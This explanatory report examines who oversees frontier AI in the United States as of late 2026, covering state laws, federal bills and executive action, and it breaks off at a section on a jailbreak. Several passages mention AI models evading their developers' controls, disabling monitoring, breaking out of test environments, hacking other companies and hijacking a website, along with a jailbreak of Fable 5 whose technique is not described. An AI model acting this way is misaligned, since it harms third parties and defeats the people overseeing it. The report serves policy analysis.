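# Who should oversee frontier AI, and which risks should come first

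## What overseeing frontier AI involves, and who does it now

Overseeing frontier AI means setting safety requirements for the most capable general-purpose AI models, checking whether the companies that build them meet those requirements, and acting when they do not. In the United States, where most of these companies are based, no single body does all of this. States do some of the work, federal agencies do some of it with the companies' consent, and the companies do much of it themselves. People who agree that the models need oversight disagree about who should have the main responsibility for it and which risk should take priority: deliberate misuse, models escaping their makers' control, or harm from ordinary use to children, workers and others.

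### Frontier models and frontier developers

Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes frontier models as large, general-purpose systems trained on vast datasets and reused across many applications. A company could not tell from that description whether a law applied to it, so legislators have defined frontier models by the computing power used to train them. California did this first, in the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). AGORA's archive copy of the statute, *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 operations. New York and Illinois have since adopted the same figure.

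An operation is one step of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers, and 10^26 is a one followed by 26 zeros. A developer trains a model by repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, to improve its outputs. The threshold covers all the arithmetic in that process, including any further training of an existing model. A chip running nonstop at a thousand trillion operations a second would take about 3,200 years to reach the threshold, and ten thousand such chips would take just under four months. In practice, only an organisation with access to a large data centre can reach it.

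The threshold measures the effort that went into a model, which is only a rough guide to what the model can do and a rougher one to how dangerous it is. It is practical, though, because a company can estimate the number before it starts training. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to consider that early certainty, along with simplicity and the possibility of outside checking, when it reviews the definitions each year. The legislature also conceded in its findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks too, and would then need further legislation.

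At the federal level, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Executive Order 14409, instead has the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide which models are "covered frontier models" based on their performance on classified tests of cyber capability. The order could therefore cover a model that had relatively little training but is good at breaking into computers, even if the state laws do not.

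A frontier developer is a company that has trained, or started to train, a frontier model. Most of the duties in the state laws fall on large frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Smaller developers have lighter duties. In California, they must publish a short report with each new model, report serious incidents and make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

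### The functions of an overseer

Oversight consists of several jobs that one body could do alone or many could share. The most basic is setting requirements. California's SB 53, for example, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework, a document on how they assess and limit catastrophic risk, but leaves most of its content to them. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds at which the developer considers a capability dangerous, the security of its unreleased model weights, and the risks of using its models internally. Each developer chooses its own thresholds, but California penalises large developers that break their own frameworks.

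Testing means examining a model to find out, for example, whether it can exploit flaws in software or whether it gives expert help to someone who wants to make a biological weapon. Developers test their own models and may invite others to test them. Executive Order 14409 called for a voluntary arrangement in which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

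An auditor examines a company, reading internal documents and interviewing staff to establish whether it did what the law and its own framework required, and may never run the model. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large frontier developer must hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. Such an audit is mainly a check on compliance, so a company with a weak framework could pass by following that framework faithfully. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026), a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would go further. The government would license private bodies, called independent verification organizations (IVOs), to also judge whether a developer's precautions are adequate.

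Somebody also has to receive reports when things go wrong. The state laws require developers to report critical safety incidents, which they define as any of the following: theft of or tampering with model weights that leads to death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about; loss of control of a model that causes death or injury; and a model's use of deception to get round its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. California allows 15 days for the report. Illinois allows 72 hours, as does the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. All three states require a developer to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. If a model escaped its developer's control without deceiving or injuring anyone, the developer would usually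 have no duty to report it.

The strongest of these powers is deciding whether a model may be released, and in the United States it belongs to the developer. Executive Order 14409 expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing or clearance before release. New York comes closest to setting a condition on release. A large developer will need a current disclosure statement on file before it may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, but the statement identifies the company's owners, addresses and contacts and does not assess safety. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that Senate negotiators wanted to give the federal government the power to block unsafe models and to place a legal duty of care on AI companies. Congress had not passed such a law by early December.

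The last function is punishing violations. In California only the state attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation. The maximum in New York is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the same figures for Illinois. These sums are modest for the companies, since $1 million is 0.2% of the revenue at which a developer counts as large. California and New York penalize missing documents, false statements, unreported incidents and breaches of the company's own framework. A developer that caused a disaster while complying with these rules would owe nothing under them, though it might be sued under other laws.

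Primary oversight is the main responsibility for setting requirements, checking that they are met, and acting when they are not. Different bodies can hold these functions, so two people who both want "federal oversight" may want different things. One may want an agency that writes the rules and leaves the checking to private auditors, while the other wants an agency that tests every model and can stop its release. Similarly, someone who defends state authority might accept federal specialists testing models for weapons-related abilities, as long as state attorneys general can still go to court.

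### Misuse, loss of control and social harm

Misuse is harm that people do with a model on purpose, as when a criminal uses one to break into a hospital's computers. Loss of control occurs when a model acts against its developer's or user's intentions in ways they cannot readily stop or correct. For example, a model doing a routine programming task might disable the monitoring software that its developer could have used to halt it. Social harm comes from ordinary use of AI, without misuse or loss of control, as when an employer's screening software turns down qualified applicants because of their age. It also includes harm to children, deception and lost work.

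Misuse can be hard to tell apart from loss of control. If a model empties thousands of bank accounts without human supervision, it may be following a thief's instructions or pursuing some other task in a way nobody foresaw, and investigators may not know which for some time. The state laws avoid the problem by covering both under the term "catastrophic risk", which they define as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of the following: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft, committed by the model without meaningful human oversight; or the model evading the control of its developer or user.

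Nearly all social harm falls outside that definition. If a chatbot injured a thousand children in separate incidents, the harm would fail the single-incident test and probably match none of the listed forms. The frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois therefore already reflect a choice about which frontier risks matter most, and legislators have dealt with social harm mostly in separate measures. The Future of Privacy Forum counted five major federal proposals on chatbots by the summer of 2026, and noted a new Connecticut law that requires employers giving notice of mass layoffs to tell the state whether the layoffs are related to their use of AI.

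### Preemption, floors and ceilings

Preemption is the rule by which federal law displaces state law on the same subject. States can also preempt local law. SB 53 overrides city and county rules from 2025 onwards on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, and does not itself apply where federal law preempts it. When Congress sets a national standard, it can make that standard a floor, which lets states require more, or a ceiling, which does not. Suppose Congress gave developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, as the Great American AI Act would. New York could keep its 72-hour deadline if the federal standard were a floor, but a ceiling would override it and give developers everywhere the full 15 days. Congress can also decide how broad a ceiling is, displacing every state law on AI or only those on a narrow subject such as the development of models.

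### Who held which function in early December 2026

Three states have enacted frontier AI laws, but only California's is in force. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's law on 27 March 2026, according to the law-firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). That law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois enacted its law in July and became the first state to require outside audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The Illinois law also takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits and some other duties start a year later.

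At the federal level, a small Commerce Department division assesses new AI models. Formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), it was recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), it receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. In November it had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research, and two former officials said a White House office had recently asked CAISSI staff to report to that office informally. The administration finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August, but had not released the text by the following month, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In September, leading AI companies joined the White House accord,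 a voluntary safety pact. ABC News reported that, as of early November, the administration had not explained how it would monitor whether the companies were implementing the accord.

| Body | Functions in early December 2026 | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Congress | Questions to federal agencies; no direct oversight of developers | No comprehensive AI law, only bills and drafts |
| Commerce Department and CAISI (now CAISSI) | Testing of models | Relies on companies' cooperation; cannot block a release |
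| National Security Agency | Tests of cyber capability; designation of covered frontier models | Classified results; voluntary access; cannot block a release |
| California | Requirements, incident reports, penalties | No state testing; no approval of releases |
| New York | None yet; requirements, incident reports and penalties from 1 January 2027 | Disclosure filing covers ownership and contacts, not safety |
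| Illinois | None yet; incident reports and penalties from 2027, mandatory outside audits from 2028 | Private auditors, whom the developers choose and pay |
| Frontier developers | Content of safety frameworks, testing, decision to release | California can penalise large developers that break their frameworks |
| Outside evaluators | Testing and review by agreement with developers | No general legal right of access; Illinois auditors gain one in 2028 |

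This division of labour may not last. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to remain but thinks Democratic control could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. Donald Trump remains president, so a bill will still need his signature or a two-thirds majority in each chamber.

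### The competing answers

There are five main answers to who should oversee frontier AI. Supporters of a federal regulator want Congress to give one agency binding national powers, since a model released in one state is available in all of them. Others would rely on the president and the security agencies, which have the secret intelligence needed to judge the gravest threats and can act within days. Defenders of state oversight say that state legislatures have written the country's only binding frontier AI laws, and that several governments trying different rules will learn faster than one. Advocates of self-governance say that developers understand their models best and can change a safeguard long before a legislature could vote on it. Those who favour independent auditors and evaluators want the checking done by people who have the technical skill and are independent of both the companies'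 commercial interests and politics.

People who put misuse first among the risks argue that models already help attackers, and that testers can measure dangerous abilities before release. Those most worried about loss of control reply that losing control might be impossible to undo, so precautions have to exist before anyone can prove they were needed. Those who would start with social harm say that AI is hurting many people now, while the catastrophes that the frontier laws address have yet to happen.

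## The case for a federal regulator created by Congress

Supporters of a federal regulator want Congress to put a civilian agency, usually within the Commerce Department, in charge of frontier AI. The agency would write binding rules, make sure someone competent checks the developers, and have the power to stop a model that is too dangerous. By early December 2026, members of Congress had drafted several such bills, but Congress had enacted none.

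### The argument from capacity

The most developed version of the argument is *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), from the Institute for Law and AI, a research organisation. Bullock argues that AI might have extremely serious consequences for national security within ten years, and possibly within two, and that if it does, government may have to intervene heavily. That work would almost certainly fall to the federal government, which has far more money and expertise than any state and is, constitutionally and in practice, the only body that could take on such complex and high-stakes security projects. Because no government can build the necessary skill in days or even months, Bullock concludes that Congress should start building it now.

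The argument holds even if disaster is unlikely, because if Congress waits until an agency is needed, it will not be able to hire an experienced staff within weeks, however much it spends. If Congress builds a capable agency now and never needs it, the country loses some money. The draft law Bullock was discussing would have authorised $100 million a year.

However, the five steps support federal capacity in general, including at the NSA. Bullock bases his case for a regulator with powers set by statute on an episode in June 2026. The Trump administration used export controls to bar Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model. In practice, Anthropic had to withdraw the model from the public altogether. Bullock leaves open whether the decision was wise, but he objects that officials improvised with powers Congress had designed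 for other purposes and gave the company no due process. He expects officials to keep dealing with dangerous models case by case unless Congress passes a new law. A statute could set out what the government must show before it stops a model and where the company can appeal.

Another, more everyday reason Bullock gives is rulemaking, an agency's power to write detailed, binding regulations under a general law. California's officials have no realistic way to demand a good safety framework. His example is xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, whose cursory description of its precautions is enough to comply. Under the June draft, the Commerce Department could have set a minimum quality for safety frameworks. New York's Department of Financial Services has some rulemaking power, but Bullock doubts that a state financial agency could regulate Californian software companies as rigorously.

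### The sponsors' reasons

The members of Congress behind the bills talk less about long-term capacity and more about companies writing their own rules. In her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, says that no other industry gets to police itself, and complains that AI companies do so while their models break out of test environments and hack other companies. Her Republican co-sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah, says more mildly that developers should show they have done the necessary work before a powerful system goes into wide use, and that an outsider should check it.

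Senator Adam Schiff, also a California Democrat, argues in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) that Congress failed when it left social media companies to regulate themselves. He is glad that the biggest AI companies are asking for regulation and likes the proposal to place independent monitors inside them, but he wants a law that requires every company to accept monitors. In a September letter to the Senate's leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), Consumer Reports, Public Citizen, the Institute for Family Studies and others also asked for mandatory rules, including standards written by government and independent audits. They argued that voluntary transparency reveals only what the companies allow.

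Other sponsors mainly want a single rulebook. In the Office of Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Obernolte, a California Republican, promises developers clear rules, and Scott Peters, a California Democrat, prefers uniform standards to fifty different sets of state rules. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, was more immediately concerned about an incident that week, in which an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's test environment. She did not want such incidents kept secret. Members who want stricter oversight can vote for the same agency as those who want uniform oversight, as long as they don't have to agree on what should happen to state laws.

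### Five designs in six months

Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) described an earlier bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, which would have kept an advanced AI system out of interstate commerce until it met safety criteria in a Department of Energy testing programme. The current series of bills began on 4 June 2026, when Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democratic partner. According to Bullock, Trahan wrote that the cyber abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had persuaded her. The two argued in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that AI would be governed regardless, and that Congress had to decide whether to build a clear national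 framework for it.

Many of the draft's 45 sections dealt with matters such as schools, labour statistics and research computing. Its frontier provisions would have made CAISI a regulator and moved it out of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which does not regulate. CAISI would have overseen reporting duties much like California's and a new system of licensed private auditors. In return, states would have lost some of their power over AI for three years, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. Industry, civil society and labour groups objected, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

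Seven weeks later, on 23 July, the two sponsors introduced the frontier provisions as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists six sponsors, three from each party, and shows that the bill was referred to two House committees the day it was introduced, with no action after that. ARI's assessment is titled *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026).

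In November Trahan released a revised FRONTIER Act, which mainly changed how the bill treats state laws. The July version would have displaced state laws on frontier transparency, audits and incident reporting, but the revision leaves stronger state laws in place, according to *The strongest AI bills yet*, a comparison in the newsletter Transformer (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Obernolte, a long-standing advocate of preempting state laws, has not formally joined the new version, though Trahan says they are still talking. The revision keeps a regulator in the Commerce Department, private assessors and a federal power to block dangerous models.

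Two more designs followed. Jacobs, Maloy and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November and had released a discussion draft by 4 December. Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act in the same week as that draft. The SAFE AI Act is now the only one of the three with sponsors from both parties, and Maloy is its only Republican sponsor.

### What FRONTIER would require

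The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) divides developers into three tiers. Each tier also has the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Threshold | Duties added at this tier |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | A public report with each new model; incident reports; no knowingly false statements in the model reports |
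| Large frontier developer | Over the past 36 months, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | A safety framework; a yearly outside audit of compliance; registration; regular reports on risks from internal use |
| Very large frontier developer | Over the past 36 months, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Continuing assessment by a licensed private organisation, with a report at least every six months |

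ArcaMax reported that the June draft used the states' revenue test. The new thresholds cover companies that spend heavily before they sell much. A laboratory with $20 million a year in revenue and $400 million a year in development costs would avoid California's heavier duties but count as large under FRONTIER. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican and co-sponsor, values the spending test because it spares startups. But a developer must meet both the revenue and spending thresholds, so one that spent billions and earned almost nothing would stay in the lowest tier.

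FRONTIER's incident-reporting rules are also broader than the states'. A developer would have 72 hours to report any loss of control of a frontier model and any unauthorised access to its weights, even if nobody was hurt. The breakout that worried Houchin would probably have to be reported.

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, appointed by the Commerce Secretary, would run the system and have 180 days to issue three sets of rules: minimum requirements for safety frameworks, licensing rules for the private assessors, and criteria for deciding when a change to a model or a framework is significant. Each set would go through notice and comment, the usual federal process in which an agency publishes a proposal and considers the public's objections before making it final. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* calls this authority narrow,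 and it is in one important way, because the Under Secretary could say what a safety framework must contain but could not set a general safety standard that every model must meet.

The fines would be much heavier than the states'. A developer that broke the reporting or assessment rules would owe up to $1 million per violation, and each day would count as a new violation, so a breach that lasted a year could cost $365 million. That is more than a fifth of average annual revenue for a company that only just qualifies for the top tier. The US attorney general could sue, and so could any state attorney general who had signed up to receive the reports.

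Developers might still find it easy to ignore assessors' recommendations. Bullock criticised the June draft because a company could hire its assessor, open its records and then do nothing about the findings. The July text requires a very large developer to answer each recommendation in writing, and the assessor to say whether the answer is adequate. It also requires the Under Secretary to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory, but does not make clear whether developers or their assessors must take it. If the rules were weak, a developer with an unfavourable assessment could carry on until the danger became an emergency.

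### Emergency orders

FRONTIER would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. An order could be partial. For example, it could deny some customers access to the model or allow its use only with certain safeguards. Unless the Secretary specified otherwise, the order would also cover modified versions of the model and any later model trained in substantial part on its outputs.

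The Secretary would first issue a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary judgement that the risk exists. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem before the order was issued. If the danger were too imminent for that, the Secretary would have to explain why in writing. The order would take effect when the developer received it and last at most 45 days. The developer could request a hearing within the first 10 days, and the Secretary would then have 30 days to hold it and decide. At the hearing, the Secretary would bear the burden of showing that adequate evidence supports the order and would have to hand over the information behind it. The provisional order would expire no later than seven days after the decision, or at the 45-day limit if that came first.

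To keep the model off the market for longer, the Secretary would need to issue a final order supported by a written finding, with facts and reasons, that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A final order would last 90 days. The Secretary could renew it for up to 90 days at a time, but each renewal would need a new finding based on current facts. The Secretary would have to lift an order once the developer had met its conditions or the danger had passed, and would have 14 days to answer a request to lift it. Congress would receive a copy of every order within three days.

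Unless the developer claims that the law itself is unconstitutional, no court could review a provisional order before a final one existed. A company could therefore lose the use of its model for more than six weeks before a judge looked at the evidence. The hearing before the final order offers limited protection, because the Secretary, or an officer the Secretary picks, would be judging the Secretary's own order. After that, the federal district court in Washington could overturn the final order only if it was arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. A judge applying that standard asks whether the Secretary had a reasoned basis for the decision and does not decide the matter afresh. The bill does at least prevent the Secretary from issuing repeated provisional orders on the same facts, and Anthropic had none of these protections in June.

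Anyone who broke an order would face a civil fine of up to $10 million a day, and a wilful violator could go to prison for up to ten years. No federal official, including the president, could use any other procedure to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. That would answer Bullock's complaint about improvised powers, but it would also concentrate the decision in the Commerce Secretary. The president could dismiss a Secretary who refused to act but could not issue the order.

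### Emergency powers or licensing

An emergency order stops a model when an official decides to act, whereas a licensing system keeps the model off the market until an official approves it. The difference matters most when the regulator is slow or short of staff, because a backlog under FRONTIER would let models be released unexamined, while one under a licensing law would delay all models, including safe ones.

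Schiff's MONITOR Act would use licensing. Hashim and colleagues say it would in effect put the Trump administration's current practice into law. They consider SAFE the strongest of the three bills because government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before anyone used them, even internally. SAFE would also allow limits on the pace of AI development, but it stops short of a full licence. The table below compares the three bills. The entries for FRONTIER's liability and dates come from the July text, and a dash marks a point that Hashim and colleagues do not discuss.

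| | FRONTIER | SAFE | MONITOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests or assesses models? | Licensed private organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies | Private verification organisations |
| Must the government approve a release? | No | No full licence, but models must pass through testing and meet federal standards | Yes |
| Who can block a model? | The Commerce Secretary, by emergency order | The Commerce Secretary | The government, by refusing approval |
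| Who is liable for harm? | No new liability; fines for breaking the act | Developers, for unintended actions that their models take against third parties | — |
| When do duties begin? | Emergency orders at once; frameworks and audits after a year; private assessments a year after the first licence | Emergency orders almost at once; most other duties after 18 months | — |

SAFE's liability rule would change a developer's incentives even if the regulator did little. If a company's model broke into a stranger's computers during a test, the victim could hold the developer responsible even though nobody had told the model to do it. FRONTIER would fine the developer for failing to report the break-in, but would not give the victim a new claim.

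### The Commerce Department as overseer

All three bills place the regulator in the Commerce Department, where CAISI already tests models. CAISI's budget of $10 million a year does not match Bullock's picture of overwhelming federal capacity, and outsiders have had little basis for judging its work since it stopped publishing its research. The smallest company in FRONTIER's top tier would have spent an average of more than $3 billion a year on AI development, over 300 times CAISI's budget. Even the $100 million in the June draft would come to about 3% of that company's annual spending, and Congress would still have had to appropriate the money separately. The July FRONTIER text authorises no such sum, and the registration fees it provides for would pay only for the registration system.

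The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that a proposed federal gate for new models would bind only as far as CAISI's capacity allows, so the agency would need enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. The paper also lends some support to SAFE. It argues that with only about five frontier laboratories in the country, government testing could be faster and more independent than a private assessment industry built from nothing. The small number of companies makes the job manageable, but $10 million is still far too little.

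A further difficulty is that the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, has, according to Bullock, generally signalled scepticism about AI safety and has not shifted his public position as some of his Cabinet colleagues have. Under FRONTIER, Lutnick would choose the Under Secretary and would have to consult them about emergency orders, but would not need their agreement. A private assessor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell Lutnick within 72 hours, but he would only have to consider the matter. Licensing would not solve this problem either, because a sceptical Secretary could approve every application.

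Bullock replies that a law outlasts the officials who first apply it. If a new danger changed minds in the administration, as Mythos did in the spring, the legal powers would already exist. Deadlines also help, because the Under Secretary would have to issue the rules within 180 days whatever the Secretary thought of them. This is a persuasive case for starting to build an agency, but it is less reassuring about the next two years, when a reluctant Secretary could meet every deadline with weak rules and never issue an order.

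### Capture and outdated rules

Regulatory capture is the tendency of an agency to end up serving the companies it regulates. Frontier AI looks prone to it because the companies are few and rich, and they know far more about their models than the government does. They are already trying to shape the law. In October Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) calls the draft much weaker than FRONTIER and argues that it might make it legally harder than it is now to keep a dangerous model off the market. Companies in every industry lobby, and circulating a draft bill is not the same as capturing an agency. Still, Anthropic presents itself as the developer that wants strict rules, and other developers are unlikely to ask for stricter ones.

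The bills contain some defences. SAFE would use government testers, whom the companies do not pay, although people who work inside a company every day may come to see things its way. FRONTIER would require the Secretary to publish final orders, with redactions, and Congress's auditors to report each year on whether the private assessors are independent of the industry. State attorneys general could sue if federal officials would not, but the July text weakens that protection because a federal lawsuit over the same violations would suspend the state's case. A Justice Department friendly to the company could take over a case and settle it cheaply.

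Andrew Freedman is the chief executive of Fathom, which backed FRONTIER. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, he said that AI changes faster than any law, so writing perfect rules and freezing them will not work. He would rely on competing private verifiers whom the government holds to account for results. Supporters of a regulator can answer that an agency exists partly so that Congress need not pass a new law for every change. FRONTIER's Under Secretary would review the framework rules every year and could order a new assessment at any time, for instance after an incident.

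The July text limits this flexibility by letting the Under Secretary raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending but not lower them. If better methods allowed a developer to build a dangerous model with fewer than 10^26 operations, the agency would have to ask Congress for a new law.

The delays in the bills are also a problem. Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE's 18-month delay its biggest weakness. If Congress passed SAFE in March 2027, most of its duties would begin in September 2028. For comparison, no state had enacted a frontier AI law 18 months before December 2026. An agency needs time to hire people and write rules, which is Bullock's fourth step, but that is also a reason to fund and staff it before its duties begin. The emergency powers meant to cover the gap would depend on the same small agency for technical advice.

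### A Congress that has not acted

The simplest objection is that this regulator does not exist and may never exist. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2025) listed only one enacted AI law as of December 2025, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which deals with intimate images published without consent. The Future of Privacy Forum likewise found that Congress had many AI bills but had made little progress towards enacting them. Irwin's *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (2026) described the Senate as still on its August recess in early September, in the week the public learned that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German website. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

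*Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that seven weeks from a discussion draft to an introduced bill is fast for Congress. Hashim and colleagues also see progress in the bills' content, because politicians who had been saying that something must be done now have bills that would grant real powers. Congress is still some way from agreement, however. The July bill had three Republican sponsors and would have overridden state laws. The three current bills would leave stronger state laws in place and have one Republican sponsor between them. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat who backed the July bill, called it imperfect but said the country needed something that could pass and that the president would sign.

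Congress's record is a good reason to keep the state laws until a federal agency is working, but it does not show that the agency would be a mistake. Bullock thought the June draft would do more harm than good as written, because it gave up too much state law, and he worried that Congress might pass one modest statute and leave it in place for years. He still wanted the bill's critics to repair it or offer a serious alternative, because he expected the White House and the security agencies to keep making these decisions in the meantime.

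## The case for oversight by the president and the security agencies

Congress has not yet created an AI regulator, but the executive branch already acts like one. Since June 2026 it has forced two frontier models off the market, reviewed others before public release, and set up a programme to fix software flaws that such models find. Officials who defend this arrangement see the most serious AI risks as national security matters, which are already the president's responsibility.

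### Secret evidence and fast-moving models

The case rests mostly on the risk of cyberattacks. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding software flaws. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, the outgoing chair of the Federal Reserve, soon called Wall Street's chief executives to an urgent meeting about it (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting*). Such a model can help a bank repair its systems or a foreign intelligence service attack them. To judge which would gain more, officials need to know which American networks have weaknesses and who is trying to exploit them. The NSA can see that kind of evidence, while a state legislature or a private auditor usually cannot. The agency also has a reason to keep its tests secret, because publishing them could show attackers what to try and let developers train their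 models to pass.

The second argument is that officials can respond to change faster than Congress can amend a law. Scott Kupor, a Silicon Valley veteran who runs the federal government's personnel office, co-chairs the president's AI task force. He told Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, that rigid legislation could become obsolete immediately. The worst course, he said, would be to write rules that assume knowledge stands still and that have unintended consequences. The FRONTIER Act's regulator, for example, would have to go back to Congress to lower the computing threshold, whereas an official with discretion could start reviewing smaller models right away.

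Kupor's argument is good against fixed technical thresholds but much weaker against a law that sets procedures, since a developer's right to a hearing does not go out of date when models improve.

### The order of 2 June 2026

President Trump almost signed a similar order on 21 May, but cancelled the ceremony because he feared the text would get in the way of America's lead over China. He signed the final version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June without a ceremony. It gave the Treasury, the Pentagon (through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (through its cyber defence agency, CISA) 60 days to build two things.

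The first was the classified cyber benchmark that the NSA's director uses to designate covered frontier models, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. The second was a voluntary framework for developers. Under the White House text, a developer can ask whether a model still in development counts as covered before giving the government 30 days of access. The developer and the government also choose together which trusted partners get the model next, so that companies running critical infrastructure can use it to repair their own systems before attackers have a similar model.

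The benchmark measures only cyber ability. A model that was mediocre at hacking would not qualify, even if it gave expert help with biological weapons or tended to evade its developer's control. This focus fits the security agencies' expertise but leaves out much of what the state laws call catastrophic risk.

The law firm Ropes & Gray considered it significant that an intelligence agency, not a civilian body, would judge commercial products. Because the criteria are secret, developers may not know in advance whether their models meet them, and the public has no chance to comment. The White House said at the time that it was "NOT conducting oversight of all new models", which would be overreach. Juan Londoño of the libertarian-leaning Cato Institute told O'Brien that the order was a step in the right direction, but that leaving so much to the NSA's director could let the government turn the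 policy against companies it was fighting with, such as Anthropic. Ten days later, the government used a different power to act against Anthropic.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic had offered Mythos only to selected organisations. On 9 June it released Fable 5, a version for the general public with safeguards meant to stop people using it for cyberattacks. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government of the release several times and that nobody had objected. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials on the evening of Thursday 11 June about a report in which it had jailbroken the model, or got round its safeguards.

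At 5:21 p.m. the next day, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a licence before it could give any foreign national access to Fable 5 or the related Mythos 5, anywhere in the world, including foreign employees at its own American offices. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply and no reliable way to check its users' nationality in that time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

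Four members of the House, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June. One of them, Jay Obernolte, introduced the FRONTIER Act the following month. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026), they asked twelve questions, including whether anyone had first asked Anthropic to fix the problem voluntarily and whether other models on the market had the same capability.

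On 26 June Lutnick partly relented. He let Anthropic again provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved American organisations that operate or defend critical infrastructure, to their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. Fable 5 stayed offline. In the letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

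Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and users regained access the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). By then the company had trained a new classifier, a program that screens requests, to block Amazon's technique. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that the classifier blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases and that CAISI agreed after its own tests that the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic also promised to look for and deal with security risks, to work with the government on standards for future releases, and to report malicious activity. Neither side has disclosed the exact terms. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or if Anthropic broke its promises, and he did not offer notice, a hearing or an appeal.

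### How dangerous was the jailbreak?

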